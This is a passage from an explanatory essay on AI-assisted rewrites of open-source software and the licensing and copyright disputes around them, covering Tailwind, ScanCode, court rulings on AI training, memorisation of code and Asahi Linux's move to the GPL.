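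AI users do contact maintainers, but often in ways that create more work than benefit, and neither side gives this problem enough weight. Koren and colleagues mention that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, classed 20% of the security reports received in 2025 as worthless AI output. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from writers for the ACM, a computing society, that coding tools give maintainers more to review while many projects lack reliable funding. According to Bleasel, a growing number of maintainers have stopped accepting outside changes altogether. These projects are struggling with too many contributions rather than the feared decline. In the model, a higher cost of upkeep would further reduce the number of published packages.

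### Tailwind CSS

Koren and colleagues' best example is Tailwind CSS, a collection of ready-made styles for web pages. The framework is free under the MIT licence. The company that develops it, Tailwind Labs, made money by selling website templates and components, usually for a single payment of a few hundred dollars. Customers found these products through the documentation.

In January 2026 Adam Wathan, who created Tailwind, explained on GitHub why he wasn't going to merge a change that would make the documentation easier for AI to read. He said visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people were using Tailwind than ever (quoted in Willison, 2026). Wathan had just laid off 75% of the engineering team, which was three of four engineers according to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts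 revenue*.

Losing visitors to AI can explain only part of the company's fall in revenue. If it had earned as much per visit as before, the 40% drop in visits would have cut revenue by 40%. Revenue fell by nearly 80%, so the company was also earning about two thirds less per visit.

Wathan gave several reasons for the fall in revenue in a later interview, Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*. When revenue peaked in early 2023, developers were still discovering Tailwind and switching to it. By the time of the interview, he felt everyone had heard of it, which is bad for a company that sells each customer something once. Free competitors had also appeared. People had begun using AI to generate page designs they might earlier have bought, so AI probably caused some of the loss in revenue per visit too. He called AI "a big part of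 the story" but not necessarily all of it.

Revenue had been dropping slowly, by around $15,000 a month, and each month Wathan assumed it had reached the bottom. When he plotted the trend late in 2025, he saw that within six or seven months the company would no longer be able to pay its staff. He made the cuts early so he could still afford good severance pay.

After Wathan talked about the layoffs on a podcast, the publicity led companies to sponsor the project, which brought in money that the documentation hadn't. By the time of the interview, sponsorship covered the company's expenses without any product sales. But Tailwind had struggled to find sponsors before, so this was more a rescue than a business model, and a project with fewer famous users could hardly count on the same response.

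Tailwind Labs joined the online-shopping company Shopify on 9 September 2026. Nichols (2026) reports in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* that Shopify bought the company and is bringing its team in-house. Wathan (2026) writes in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that people install the Tailwind framework more than 110 million times a week. The framework will stay under the MIT licence, and the same team will maintain it. Existing customers keep what they bought, but Tailwind Labs has stopped taking new customers.

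Tailwind's business suffered as people had feared, but the software has survived so far. Three engineers lost their jobs and the company stopped selling its products, but the framework still has paid maintainers, who now depend on one employer's willingness to fund them. Tailwind's maker lost income even though nobody had cloned the framework and its name, licence and code stayed in use. Like the economic model, the case is therefore evidence about AI use in general rather than AI rewrites.

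### A project that was cloned

The case of ScanCode comes closer to what the critics of Malus fear. ScanCode is a free tool that finds licences and copyright notices in code, and more than 700 people have contributed to it. Ombredanne's *An AI agent ported our codebase from Python to Rust* describes how somebody used an AI agent to convert ScanCode early in 2026. Ombredanne is ScanCode's lead maintainer, so this is one side's account.

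The agent first tried an existing Rust library for detecting licences, but the results weren't good enough. It then followed ScanCode's own design more and more closely, using the project's tests to check its work. ScanCode has more than 90,000 automated tests, and Ombredanne thinks they made the port possible because the agent could keep correcting the code without understanding it.

The port's developers called it an independent rewrite inspired by ScanCode, but Ombredanne calls it a mechanical translation. They released it under a name that infringed ScanCode's trademark and without the copyright notices, including those of other projects whose code ScanCode contains. ScanCode's Apache licence would have allowed the port if the developers had kept the notices, marked their changes and chosen another name. After the maintainers complained, the developers partly corrected the name and restored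 only some of the missing notice text.

They also contacted ScanCode's users and suggested switching to the port. According to its published benchmark, the port was 10 to 100 times faster, but Ombredanne found that it skipped files and missed licences. This fits McQuaid's warning, since users of a compliance tool may not notice what it misses.

ScanCode's authors lost their credit, so the first step of the chain clearly happened here. The port's developers attempted the second step by approaching users directly. Ombredanne also describes time lost to a wider flow of poor AI-written reports, but doesn't say how many users, contributors or sponsors left ScanCode for the port. No other project appears to have published a measurement of such a loss from a clone. Comparing ScanCode's downloads and outside contributions before and after the campaign would be a start, although other changes that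 year could easily hide a small effect.

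## Disputes over AI training and the ownership of AI output

Many of Malus's critics traced the problem to AI companies training their models on other people's work without asking. Tangermann called this a "foundational" sin and saw cloned software as one of its results, along with AI-written books that rip off real authors. McQuaid, the Homebrew developer, told 404 Media that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic treat the entire internet as training data, then claim that the output is a new work that carries no obligations. He thought this approach "arguably made inevitable" the theory behind Malus.

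One user in the Lemmy thread about 404 Media's story argued that the GPL covers derivative works, and that language models' output is derivative because they learn from GPL code. On this view, everything they write must be under the GPL or, if the training data had conflicting licences, infringes copyright. Others made the narrower objection that a model trained on a package can't be a clean room for it. One of them wrote that Malus would have to prove the original wasn't in the training data, and that the chance of this was "close to zero" with a big company's model.

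### Three questions about one package

These complaints mix up three legal questions. Suppose a volunteer publishes datekit, an invented AGPL package with 100 functions for handling dates. An AI company downloads it along with millions of other packages and trains a model on them. Later, an online shop orders a rewrite from a service like Malus, which has the model write new code from datekit's documentation. Ninety-nine of the new functions look nothing like the originals, but the one that calculates public holidays matches datekit's almost word for word, including an odd comment about Easter.

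| Question | Whom it concerns | Likely answer for datekit in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Did training on datekit infringe copyright? | The AI company | Perhaps not |
| Does the rewrite copy protected expression? | The shop and the rewriting service | Perhaps, in the holiday function |
| Does anyone own the new code? | The shop and anyone who wants to copy from it | Probably not |

If the AI company had trained on a stolen copy of a private program, it could be liable even if the rewrite copied nothing. If the shop's engineers had written half the new code themselves, the shop could own that half, but the holiday function would still be a problem.

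McQuaid's connection is therefore legally weaker than it sounds. AI companies admit that they copy works for training and argue that the law excuses it. Clean-room developers instead argue that they copied nothing protected. Judges could reject the AI companies' argument and still accept a rewrite, or the other way round.

### Training on other people's work

In the United States, the argument over training is mostly about fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. They favour "transformative" uses, which have a new purpose, over uses that replace the original.

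The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the news agency AP (2026) reported that another judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling on training in that case.

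The part of the case that the authors won wouldn't help datekit's author much. An AI company doesn't need a pirate site to get an open-source package, because the licence lets anyone download it. The settlement also covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, and few volunteers are likely to have registered a package.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about the company's use of books by 13 authors to train its Llama models. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), an entry on a lawsuit-tracking site, explains that Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but they had given the court no evidence of it. Chhabria also wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with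 the ones it was trained on. The ruling applied only to those authors and the evidence they had brought.

MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the authors asked Chhabria in June 2026 to let them appeal. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports their argument that judges had already given conflicting answers to a new question.

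Market harm is hard for maintainers to prove, because those who give their packages away have no sales to lose. A company that sells exceptions to a copyleft licence could prove it more easily by pointing to customers who bought a rewrite instead. Tailwind Labs' revenue fell by nearly 80%, but its founder blamed several causes, and a court would want to know how much of the loss came from AI trained on Tailwind's own work.

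An appeals court ruled on fair use in AI training for the first time in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points in a court's opinion. Ross, a start-up, used material that included headnotes to train a rival research tool. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross, which had already gone out of business.

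TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright because editors had to choose which legal issue to cover and which facts to include. Ross had never shown the headnotes to its users, but it had used them to build a product that did the same job as Westlaw. She called this use "minimally transformative at best".

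Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross's AI didn't generate text, that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that Ross competed more directly with the owner than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expected others to test its reasoning almost at once. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, that the court's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants.

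Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court got merger wrong. Merger is the legal term for Justice Bradley's point about the ruled lines, that copyright can't protect an expression when there is hardly any other way to express the idea. A lot of code has only a few sensible forms, so rewrites would be riskier if courts in general became stricter about merger. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross asked the full court in November to reconsider, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every turn.

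*Ross* is the most favorable of these cases for datekit's author, but its facts match only in part. The AI company trained a general-purpose model, which looks more like *Kadrey*. The rewriting service makes a direct substitute for datekit, but it may not have trained anything. A company that trained a model on one package to replace it would look much more like Ross.

None of these rulings was about open-source code. If datekit's author sued an AI company over training, the company would probably win, because both rulings on training general-purpose models favoured the AI company.

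Even a win against the AI company wouldn't make every rewrite a derivative work, which the Lemmy user's argument requires. Chhabria rejected a version of that argument in November 2023, at an early stage of *Kadrey*. The plaintiffs had argued that they didn't need to show any similarity between their books and Llama's output, because Meta had copied the books in full for training. Chhabria held that they did need to show similarity. On that view, the 99 new functions don't infringe copyright, even if training the model did.

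### The missing notices in Copilot's code

The leading case about code is *Doe v. GitHub*. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts much of the world's open-source software and sells Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot had learned from their public code and could reproduce it without their names or licences. Their complaint included examples of output that they called "essentially verbatim" copies.

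They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law of 1998. The section forbids people to remove or alter copyright management information, such as an author's name or licence terms, when they know or should know that this will help infringement. It appeals to programmers because it seems to suit complaints about attribution, and because they can claim damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proving lost sales.

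On 16 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of this claim. The programmers had shown a real enough risk of harm to be allowed to sue. But Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote that Copilot creates new works that "never contained that information" and does not remove anything from an existing copy.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026). So did CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported GitHub, in *Doe v. Github* (2026), though its headline that the court had saved AI training goes too far. The programmers also claimed that GitHub stripped the notices from stored software in order to train Copilot, as Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises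 it. The judges refused to consider this claim because the programmers had forfeited it, so someone else can still raise it.

The court also didn't decide whether the near-verbatim copies infringed copyright. By the time of the appeal, the programmers had only two claims for breach of contract and the section 1202 claim, which was the subject of the appeal. CCIA acknowledges that AI-written code can still infringe, and that a close match can be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice.

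This decision helps Malus. A developer who finds a rewrite of their MIT-licensed code without the required notice can't win under section 1202(b) just by showing that the notice is missing. They would have to show that someone removed the notice from a copy of the code. A service that keeps the source away from its agents would rarely do that, but someone who gives an agent the original files and tells it to drop the headers might.

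PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the ruling one day later against music publishers who had sued it over song lyrics. On 21 October, the judge was due to hear both sides' requests for a decision without a trial.

### How much code models remember

A rewrite can copy a package's code even if the agents were never shown it, because models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them. One Lemmy commenter said that a language model "feels like a very wierd compression algorithm". If that is right, the agent writing the new code may already contain a copy of the old code.

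GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in reply to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that lyrics fixed in a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) count as a reproduction. It found that the EU exception for text and data mining did not excuse this copying. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, not the users who typed the prompts. OpenAI could appeal this first-instance judgment.

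A week earlier, by contrast, the High Court in London had held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator's model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because it didn't store them. The two courts applied different laws to different evidence, but a company selling rewrites across Europe couldn't assume that either ruling would apply everywhere.

GEMA could prove its case because the lyrics were recognisable in the output. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 14 language models reproduce open-source code. It first worked out how similar two pieces of code must be before independent creation stops being believable, then measured the share of the models' code completions that were at least that similar to existing open-source work. That share was between 0.88% and 2.01% even for the best-performing models. Most models also failed to supply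 the right licence information for such code, especially when the licence was copyleft.

Testing a few functions can't show that a whole package is free of close matches, because a risk of one or two per cent per function adds up. If each of datekit's 100 functions carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one close match in the rewrite would be between 59% and 87%. This is a rough illustration, since the risks aren't independent and the models are about two years old. The match could also be with a project other than datekit, and some matching code would be too ordinary for copyright to protect.

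Memorisation is very uneven, too. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that even the largest models tested had not memorised most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of a few famous ones, including the first Harry Potter novel. If code behaves the same way, the packages most at risk of being reproduced from memory are those that thousands of projects have copied into their own files, such as left-pad. An obscure package would be at less risk, but the agent would also be worse at rewriting it.

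Writing from documentation reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The agent works without the old code, but it still gets the names of the public functions, which must stay the same for other programs to work. Those names could be enough to make the model reproduce original code from its training data. Phalus, the free copy of Malus, compares the finished package with the source, which would catch a wholesale copy. It would probably miss datekit's holiday function, because one matching function in a hundred barely changes the overall score. Checking each function for matching passages would work better.

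Training also undermines a clean room as evidence of independent work. Davidian's microcode helped NEC because Davidian had never seen Intel's, so any resemblance suggested that the task left little choice in how to write the code. If a model trained on datekit writes similar code, the resemblance could come from the task or from the model's memory of datekit, and it is hard to tell which. Datekit's author must still prove copying, but can much more easily argue that the model had access to datekit, because the package is public and the model was trained on public code.

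A service could avoid the problem by using a model that was never trained on the package. According to Plagiarism Today, it would be very difficult to train a coding model without exposing it to open-source software. Excluding only copyleft code is more realistic. BigCode, a research collaboration, trained its 2023 model StarCoder on permissively licensed code and let developers opt out. It would be easier to argue that such a model had rewritten an AGPL package independently, unless its training data included AGPL code that someone had pasted into a permissively licensed project. But StarCoder is far weaker than today's leading models, and most permissive licences also require attribution.

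### The labour in a clean room

Rose, the copyright specialist who thought push-button rewrites were technically lawful, works for Public Knowledge, which joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief in the GitHub case. Rose told 404 Media that "much of our law was designed with human scale inefficiencies in mind" and gave the labour a clean-room rewrite takes as an example.

Courts did not decide the early clean-room cases by how much work the rewrite took. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court also declined to base copyright on labour, holding that the work of compiling a telephone directory did not give the publisher copyright in the listings. If hard work can't create a copyright, it is difficult to see why an independent program should count as a copy because it took little work to write.

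Rose's point has more force under fair use, where judges also ask what would happen to the market if many people did what the defendant did. When a rewrite took a team of engineers months, few others would have done the same. Now that a rewrite can cost a cent per kilobyte, a judge could take the prospect of mass copying seriously. But this matters only if the rewrite copies something protected, since otherwise it doesn't need a fair use defense.

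The British patent attorneys at Marks & Clerk are more doubtful. They accept that an AI that extracts only ideas from a program exploits a weakness in copyright. But they don't think the courts have fully settled whether the second model's training makes its output a copy of the original expression. They also warn that the first court to consider an AI clean room might find it infringing. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on one.

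Rose and Marks & Clerk disagree less than they seem to, because Rose was judging the method as Malus describes it, while Marks & Clerk ask whether a model trained on the code can really work only from a specification. In datekit, Rose's answer applies to the 99 new functions, and Marks & Clerk's concern applies to the holiday function. A rewriting service can therefore follow a lawful method and still deliver an infringing package, and the customer has no simple way to tell whether the package infringes.

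One of two precautions Marks & Clerk suggest for software owners is to consider patents, which can cover what a program does. But patents cost money, require a new invention and are unpopular with open-source developers. A date-handling package would be unlikely to qualify.

The other suggestion is to publish less documentation, so that an AI agent has less to build a specification from. This would hurt people who use the package properly. It also wouldn't stop anyone from giving the agent the source code itself, as Ayrey and Nolan did on stage with left-pad.

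### Who owns the new code

Ayrey and Nolan promise that Malus customers will "own outright" the code they receive. Plagiarism Today calls this completely untrue, because AI-generated work gets no copyright in the United States. The main authority is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture and named an AI system as its only author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

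Thaler's case was easy because he claimed no human contribution in his application, but most AI-assisted work is less clear-cut. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't make someone the author of the output, but that people can own what they add, change or creatively arrange. An engineer who heavily edits a model's code may therefore own the edited parts. Malus customers contribute only the list of packages they upload, so Plagiarism Today is probably right about them.

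The UK's 1988 copyright act protected computer-generated works with no human author, and treated whoever made the arrangements for the work as its author. Under this rule, a company in the UK might own a rewrite that a company in the US could not. The government later consulted on dropping the rule.

If the holiday function copies datekit's expression, that part still belongs to datekit's author, whatever the shop or Malus put in the licence. Nobody owns the rest of the code, so the MalusCorp-0 licence has little effect on it, since nobody needs permission to copy it. For a similar reason, Blanchard moved chardet to a licence that places no conditions on users.

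The shop may not mind, since it wanted to keep its product's code closed and can do so by keeping the code secret. Companies that use AI to write software are already relying more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. They also record what their engineers contributed and keep people involved in the most valuable projects. But if the rewritten code leaked and spread, it would lose trade secret protection, and the shop could not use copyright to stop strangers from copying it.

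Open-source authors can't keep their code secret, so the same rule could harm them more. A copyleft licence works only where copyright would otherwise forbid copying. If datekit's author had an AI agent write half of the next version and barely edited the result, the AGPL might not bind anyone who used that half. A company could then copy it without paying for a rewrite.

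## Asahi Linux and other projects that changed their terms

Fear of AI rewrites led Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Macs with Apple's own processors, to announce in early November 2026 that it would move all its code from the MIT licence to the GPL. Prakash (2026), in *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL*, thinks it is the first major project to adopt copyleft specifically because of AI-assisted licence laundering. Earlier projects that changed their licences mostly wanted to stop cloud companies from selling their software as a service.

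### The work behind the code

Asahi's developers have to find out how Apple's hardware works before they can write drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control each device. They run macOS under their own program, m1n1, and study how macOS uses the hardware.

The announcement appeared in Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026), which also shows how long this work can take. In January 2024 the project promised to support Thunderbolt, a fast connection for docks and other devices, within the year. It delivered a first, partial version in 2026, after a developer named Sven worked on it for nearly five years alongside other tasks. One obstacle was that macOS resets each Thunderbolt controller by changing a few bits in another part of the chip, and for some time those changes looked like noise.

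Anyone who reads the finished driver can see which bits to change. Prakash wouldn't be surprised if similar projects followed Asahi, because the first version takes years of effort and a rewrite is much easier.

### The accusation

Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes Asahi's developers on licensing. They write that they learned "some time ago" of several attempts to hijack their work. In some extreme cases, people took unfinished features from the developers' personal forks (their own working copies of the code) and either published them without credit or had a language model rewrite the code "to obfuscate its origin". According to Asahi, the aim was "replacing the project and aggressively monetising Linux on Apple Silicon".

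Asahi named nobody, so outsiders can't compare the suspect code with the original and, for now, have only Asahi's word for the accusation. If it did name a project, the dates in the personal forks could help show whose version came first.

The developers also write that the MIT licence "explicitly allows this", which is only partly right. The licence lets people copy and sell even unfinished code, but anyone who published it without the copyright notice had already broken the licence.

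### Guesses about who copied

Prakash mentions two projects that have clashed with Asahi, but stresses that Asahi named neither. Aurora Silicon develops a graphics driver called Borealis, which began as a copy of Asahi's driver, HoneyKrisp. Gravity Linux split from Asahi because Asahi refuses AI-written code. Prakash adds that Gravity doesn't fit the description, since it sells nothing and is open about using AI. It plans to shut down once standard Linux includes its drivers.

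Other people suspected that the announcement was about Omarchy, a Linux system with AI agents built into the desktop. Its creator, David Heinemeier Hansson (DHH), also created the web framework Ruby on Rails. In *Introducing Omarchy M*, DHH (2026) presented a team for Apple machines and promised to "finish what Asahi started". According to the headline of *Asahi Linux abandonne MIT et adopte pleinement la licence GPL*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, Asahi's change followed the release of Omarchy 4.5, which relies on Asahi's installer. But the MIT licence permits that use, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the change was about Omarchy.

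In *First We Take Manhattan*, an email interview, Prakash (2026) asked DHH whether the change was a response to Omarchy. DHH said it might be, but it didn't matter. The Linux kernel is already under the GPL, and DHH said Omarchy complies with that license and publishes its own kernel changes.

Even with names, copying could be hard to prove. In his September post, DHH credits Scott Jones with getting the display controller working on one of the M3 laptops, and Asahi announced display controller support for M3 machines in its November report. Two drivers for the same chip have to send it much the same instructions, so similar code wouldn't show that either side had copied the other.

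### From MIT to GPL

Asahi can probably make the change without asking its past contributors, because anyone may release later versions of MIT code under other terms. The LGPL did not allow Blanchard to do this with chardet.

Some of Asahi Linux's code already let users choose between the GPL and MIT. The project's *Copyright policy*, written before the change, includes a sample file header that offers this choice. For files with that header, Asahi only has to stop offering MIT on new versions. Prakash notes that the announcement doesn't explain how Asahi will relicense existing contributions, or whether every contributor agreed. The developers may want everyone's agreement to avoid conflict, even if they don't legally need it.

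The GPL will cover only what Asahi adds from now on. Everyone who has the older code can keep using it under MIT, as Prakash pointed out to DHH. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) reported in mid-November that the transition had begun but wasn't complete.

The graphics drivers may be an exception. Under the old policy, code that Asahi's developers write for another project takes that project's licence. Linux gets most of its graphics drivers from Mesa, which uses the MIT licence. If the rule stays, Asahi's Mesa drivers will remain permissively licensed, including HoneyKrisp, which Aurora Silicon copied. If Asahi drops the rule, it may struggle to get new drivers into Mesa.

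### What the GPL adds

If an AI rewrite can escape copyleft, moving to a copyleft licence looks like a strange defence. Whether it helps depends on what the other side does with the code:

| What someone does with Asahi's code | Under MIT | Under the GPL |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a copy without the notice | Breaks the licence | Breaks the licence |
| Sells a closed product that contains a copy, with the notice | Allowed | Breaks the licence |
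| Has an AI reword the code closely and sells the result as a closed product | Breaks the licence if the result is a derivative work and lacks the notice | Breaks the licence if the result is a derivative work |
| Has an AI write new code from facts about the hardware | The licence doesn't apply | The licence doesn't apply |

The clearest gain is in the second row, which covers a problem unrelated to AI. Asahi's historical example, Wine, a program that runs Windows software on Linux, had the same problem. Companies built closed products on Wine's permissively licensed code and sold them, so the project moved to the LGPL in 2002. That stopped companies from closing off new Wine code, but it doesn't show whether copyleft works against people who disguise what they took.

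The GPL could help against close rewording. If a court found that the new code was a derivative work, as it might with a line-by-line translation, restoring a notice would not be enough. The company could sell the product only if it published the reworded driver's source under the GPL. Asahi's complaint that people "lazily" rewrote its code suggests that at least some of the rewrites were close rewordings.

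Asahi would first have to discover the copying. Slashdot repeats Prakash's argument that copying is easier to spot if a product's source has to be public, but this helps only with people who obey the GPL. Someone who believes an AI rewrite has freed them from the licence won't publish the source, so the evidence will stay hidden.

Neither licence protects the facts about the hardware, though these may be the most valuable part of the code. Sven's discovery about resetting the Thunderbolt controller is a fact about Apple's chip, so anyone may use it in their own driver. Asahi depends on the same freedom when it studies macOS. Drivers may be easier to rewrite lawfully than most programs, because the hardware determines so much of what they do.

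Escaping the GPL is also worth far more to some companies than escaping MIT, so some that would have complied with MIT may now find a rewrite worth paying for. They would then have to maintain it themselves as Apple releases new chips.

The GPL also allows people to make money from the software. A rival can sell a Linux system for Macs, and even include closed applications, provided it shares the source of any GPL programs it distributes. If Omarchy complies with the GPL, as DHH says it does, the licence won't stop it from replacing Asahi.

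In return, copyleft normally lets a project use other people's improvements. Asahi has largely given this up for AI-written code, because its rules forbid such contributions. DHH told Prakash it was fair to be disappointed that Omarchy's advances can't go back into the main project. Users can still get the improvements that Asahi refuses, but they may have to go to a rival for them.

The GPL will be most effective against companies that want to sell closed products and care about obeying the law, and much less effective against the anonymous rewriters who prompted the change.

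### The objection from the BSD projects

The strongest criticism came from developers of the BSD systems, free operating systems that favour permissive licences. Asahi had chosen the MIT licence partly so that these developers could reuse its code, and under its old policy it asked for whole drivers to be available under a permissive licence for the same reason. Mac owners following OpenBSD's installation instructions run the Asahi installer first, and OpenBSD also relies on m1n1 to start up.

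The GPL doesn't restrict running a program, so OpenBSD's users can keep using the installer and m1n1. The change affects drivers more, because anyone who distributed a BSD kernel containing a new GPL-only driver would have to follow the GPL's terms for the combined work, which the BSD projects want to avoid. Their developers can still use the older MIT code, or read the new drivers for facts about the hardware and write their own.

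The change to the GPL will therefore keep BSD developers who respect the licence from using the new code, but it may not stop people who use AI to launder code. Those who have already ignored the MIT notice may ignore the GPL too.

### Cal.com and the fear of attackers

Cal.com, which makes appointment-booking software, closed its code altogether because of AI. *Revue de presse de l’April pour la semaine 17 de l’année 2026* (echarp, 2026), a French press review, identifies it as the company in a ZDNET story of 21 April about a business that left open source because of AI.

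Cal.com announced on 14 April that it would close its source code, after five years of publishing it. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, chief executive Bailey Pumfleet gives "one simple reason: security". He argues that attackers can now have an AI search public code systematically for weaknesses, which used to take a skilled person a long time. He compares open source to handing out "the blueprints to the vault". The post doesn't mention clones.

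He gave the same reason on a panel in May, recorded as *is open source ai rewriting the rules* (2026), and added that AI tools give inconsistent answers. A company can therefore fix everything one scanner finds and still miss a hole that an attacker's scanner will catch.

WhyOps quotes a Hacker News commenter who suspected that Cal.com's real motive was to stop people from using AI to "copyright-wash" its product. This is only a guess, and Cal.com's release of a hobbyist edition, Cal.diy, counts against it. That edition is under the MIT licence, so anyone can copy it without an AI rewrite. But Pumfleet says that the commercial version has since diverged a great deal, with major rewrites of how it handles logins and data. Closing the commercial version makes those parts harder to clone, whether or not the company intended that.

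FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* (2026) accepts that Cal.com closed its code for security reasons but doubts that this will work. It describes a test in which an AI model worked out what a 1986 Apple IIe program did and found a bug in it from the machine code alone. This would worry a company that ships finished programs to its customers, but it matters less for an online service, because most of the program stays on the company's servers, where an attacker can't simply download it.

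### Ladybird, Godot and incoming code

Ladybird, a web browser being built from scratch, no longer accepts outside contributions. The game engine Godot has banned AI-written code. These rules address poor AI submissions, which take maintainers' time to review. They don't prevent cloning, because Ladybird's BSD licence and Godot's MIT licence still let anyone copy the code, with or without an AI.

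Ladybird's rule is simpler to apply, but it turns away careful people who write their own code. The project may have fewer maintainers later, since many start by sending in a small fix. Godot can still accept such fixes, but its reviewers have to judge whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Asahi Linux's ban on AI-written contributions has more to do with copying. Contributors who break it get one warning, then a permanent ban. Asahi objects partly on legal grounds, because a model's output may contain code from its training data that the project has no right to publish. Asahi is trying to avoid laundering other people's code itself. The ban should also make its new licence easier to enforce, since AI-written code may have no copyright.

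### Licences aimed at AI training

Two proposals would use licences to control AI training. The first, a researchers' proposal that the press reported in June 2026, would extend copyleft from code to the models trained on it. An AI company that trained a model on code under such a licence would have to share the model on open terms too.

The other is a licence for companies that sell software but let customers see the source. *Auditable Commercial License (ACL) v1.0* (2026), published by the Estonian company MarketAlly, lets customers read, run and change the code internally, but not pass it on or offer it as an online service. Each version moves to the permissive Apache licence four years after its release, or sooner if the seller goes bankrupt or falls silent for 180 days.

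Section 2.3 of the licence forbids using the code as AI training data. As MarketAlly describes it, the ban depends on what the customer knows, so an unwitting breach may not count. The clause still allows ordinary use of AI tools, such as an engineer asking a coding assistant for help, but customers must pass the restriction on to their AI suppliers. MarketAlly says this is not an open-source licence, and it couldn't be one, because open-source licences have to allow every kind of use.

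Both proposals have the same weakness, since a copyright licence can't bind someone who doesn't need its permission. If training is fair use, as two US judges have held for general-purpose models, an AI company that finds the code online can train on it without accepting the licence, and the copyleft scheme wouldn't apply to the model. If courts decide that training needs permission, the company would have to accept the terms, leave the code out or negotiate with its owner.

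A contract can forbid people who agree to it from doing things that copyright law allows. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced the licence on a CD of telephone listings, although copyright probably didn't protect the listings themselves. But in 2022 another appeals court held that federal copyright law overrode a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions. So some US courts may not enforce even a clear agreement.

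The ACL is more likely than the copyleft scheme to work as a contract, because it is meant for business customers who would normally sign or accept terms. It could bind those customers, who could in turn bind their AI suppliers. It would be much harder to enforce against a company that came across a leaked copy and never agreed to anything. Most of the companies the copyleft scheme is aimed at would be in that position, because anyone can download the code it covers.

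In the European Union, by contrast, an exception for text and data mining lets companies copy works they can lawfully access, but owners can opt out of commercial training. A licence clause that forbids training could therefore remove that permission even if no contract exists. For works online, the owner generally has to opt out in a machine-readable form, so a sentence deep in a licence file may not be enough.

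A training ban wouldn't stop a service like Malus even if it were effective everywhere, because the service's agents could still work from the package's documentation. The ban might even help it by removing the risk that the model reproduces the original code from memory.

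## AI clones of commercial software

When Malus spread in the spring, some programmers wanted the same method used on commercial software, and one asked for a service that would put closed programs under the AGPL. By October 2026 a few developers were doing something close to that, having AI rebuild well-known commercial products and giving the results away. Their work casts doubt on the common belief that AI rewriting mainly hurts open source.

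### ArtCraft

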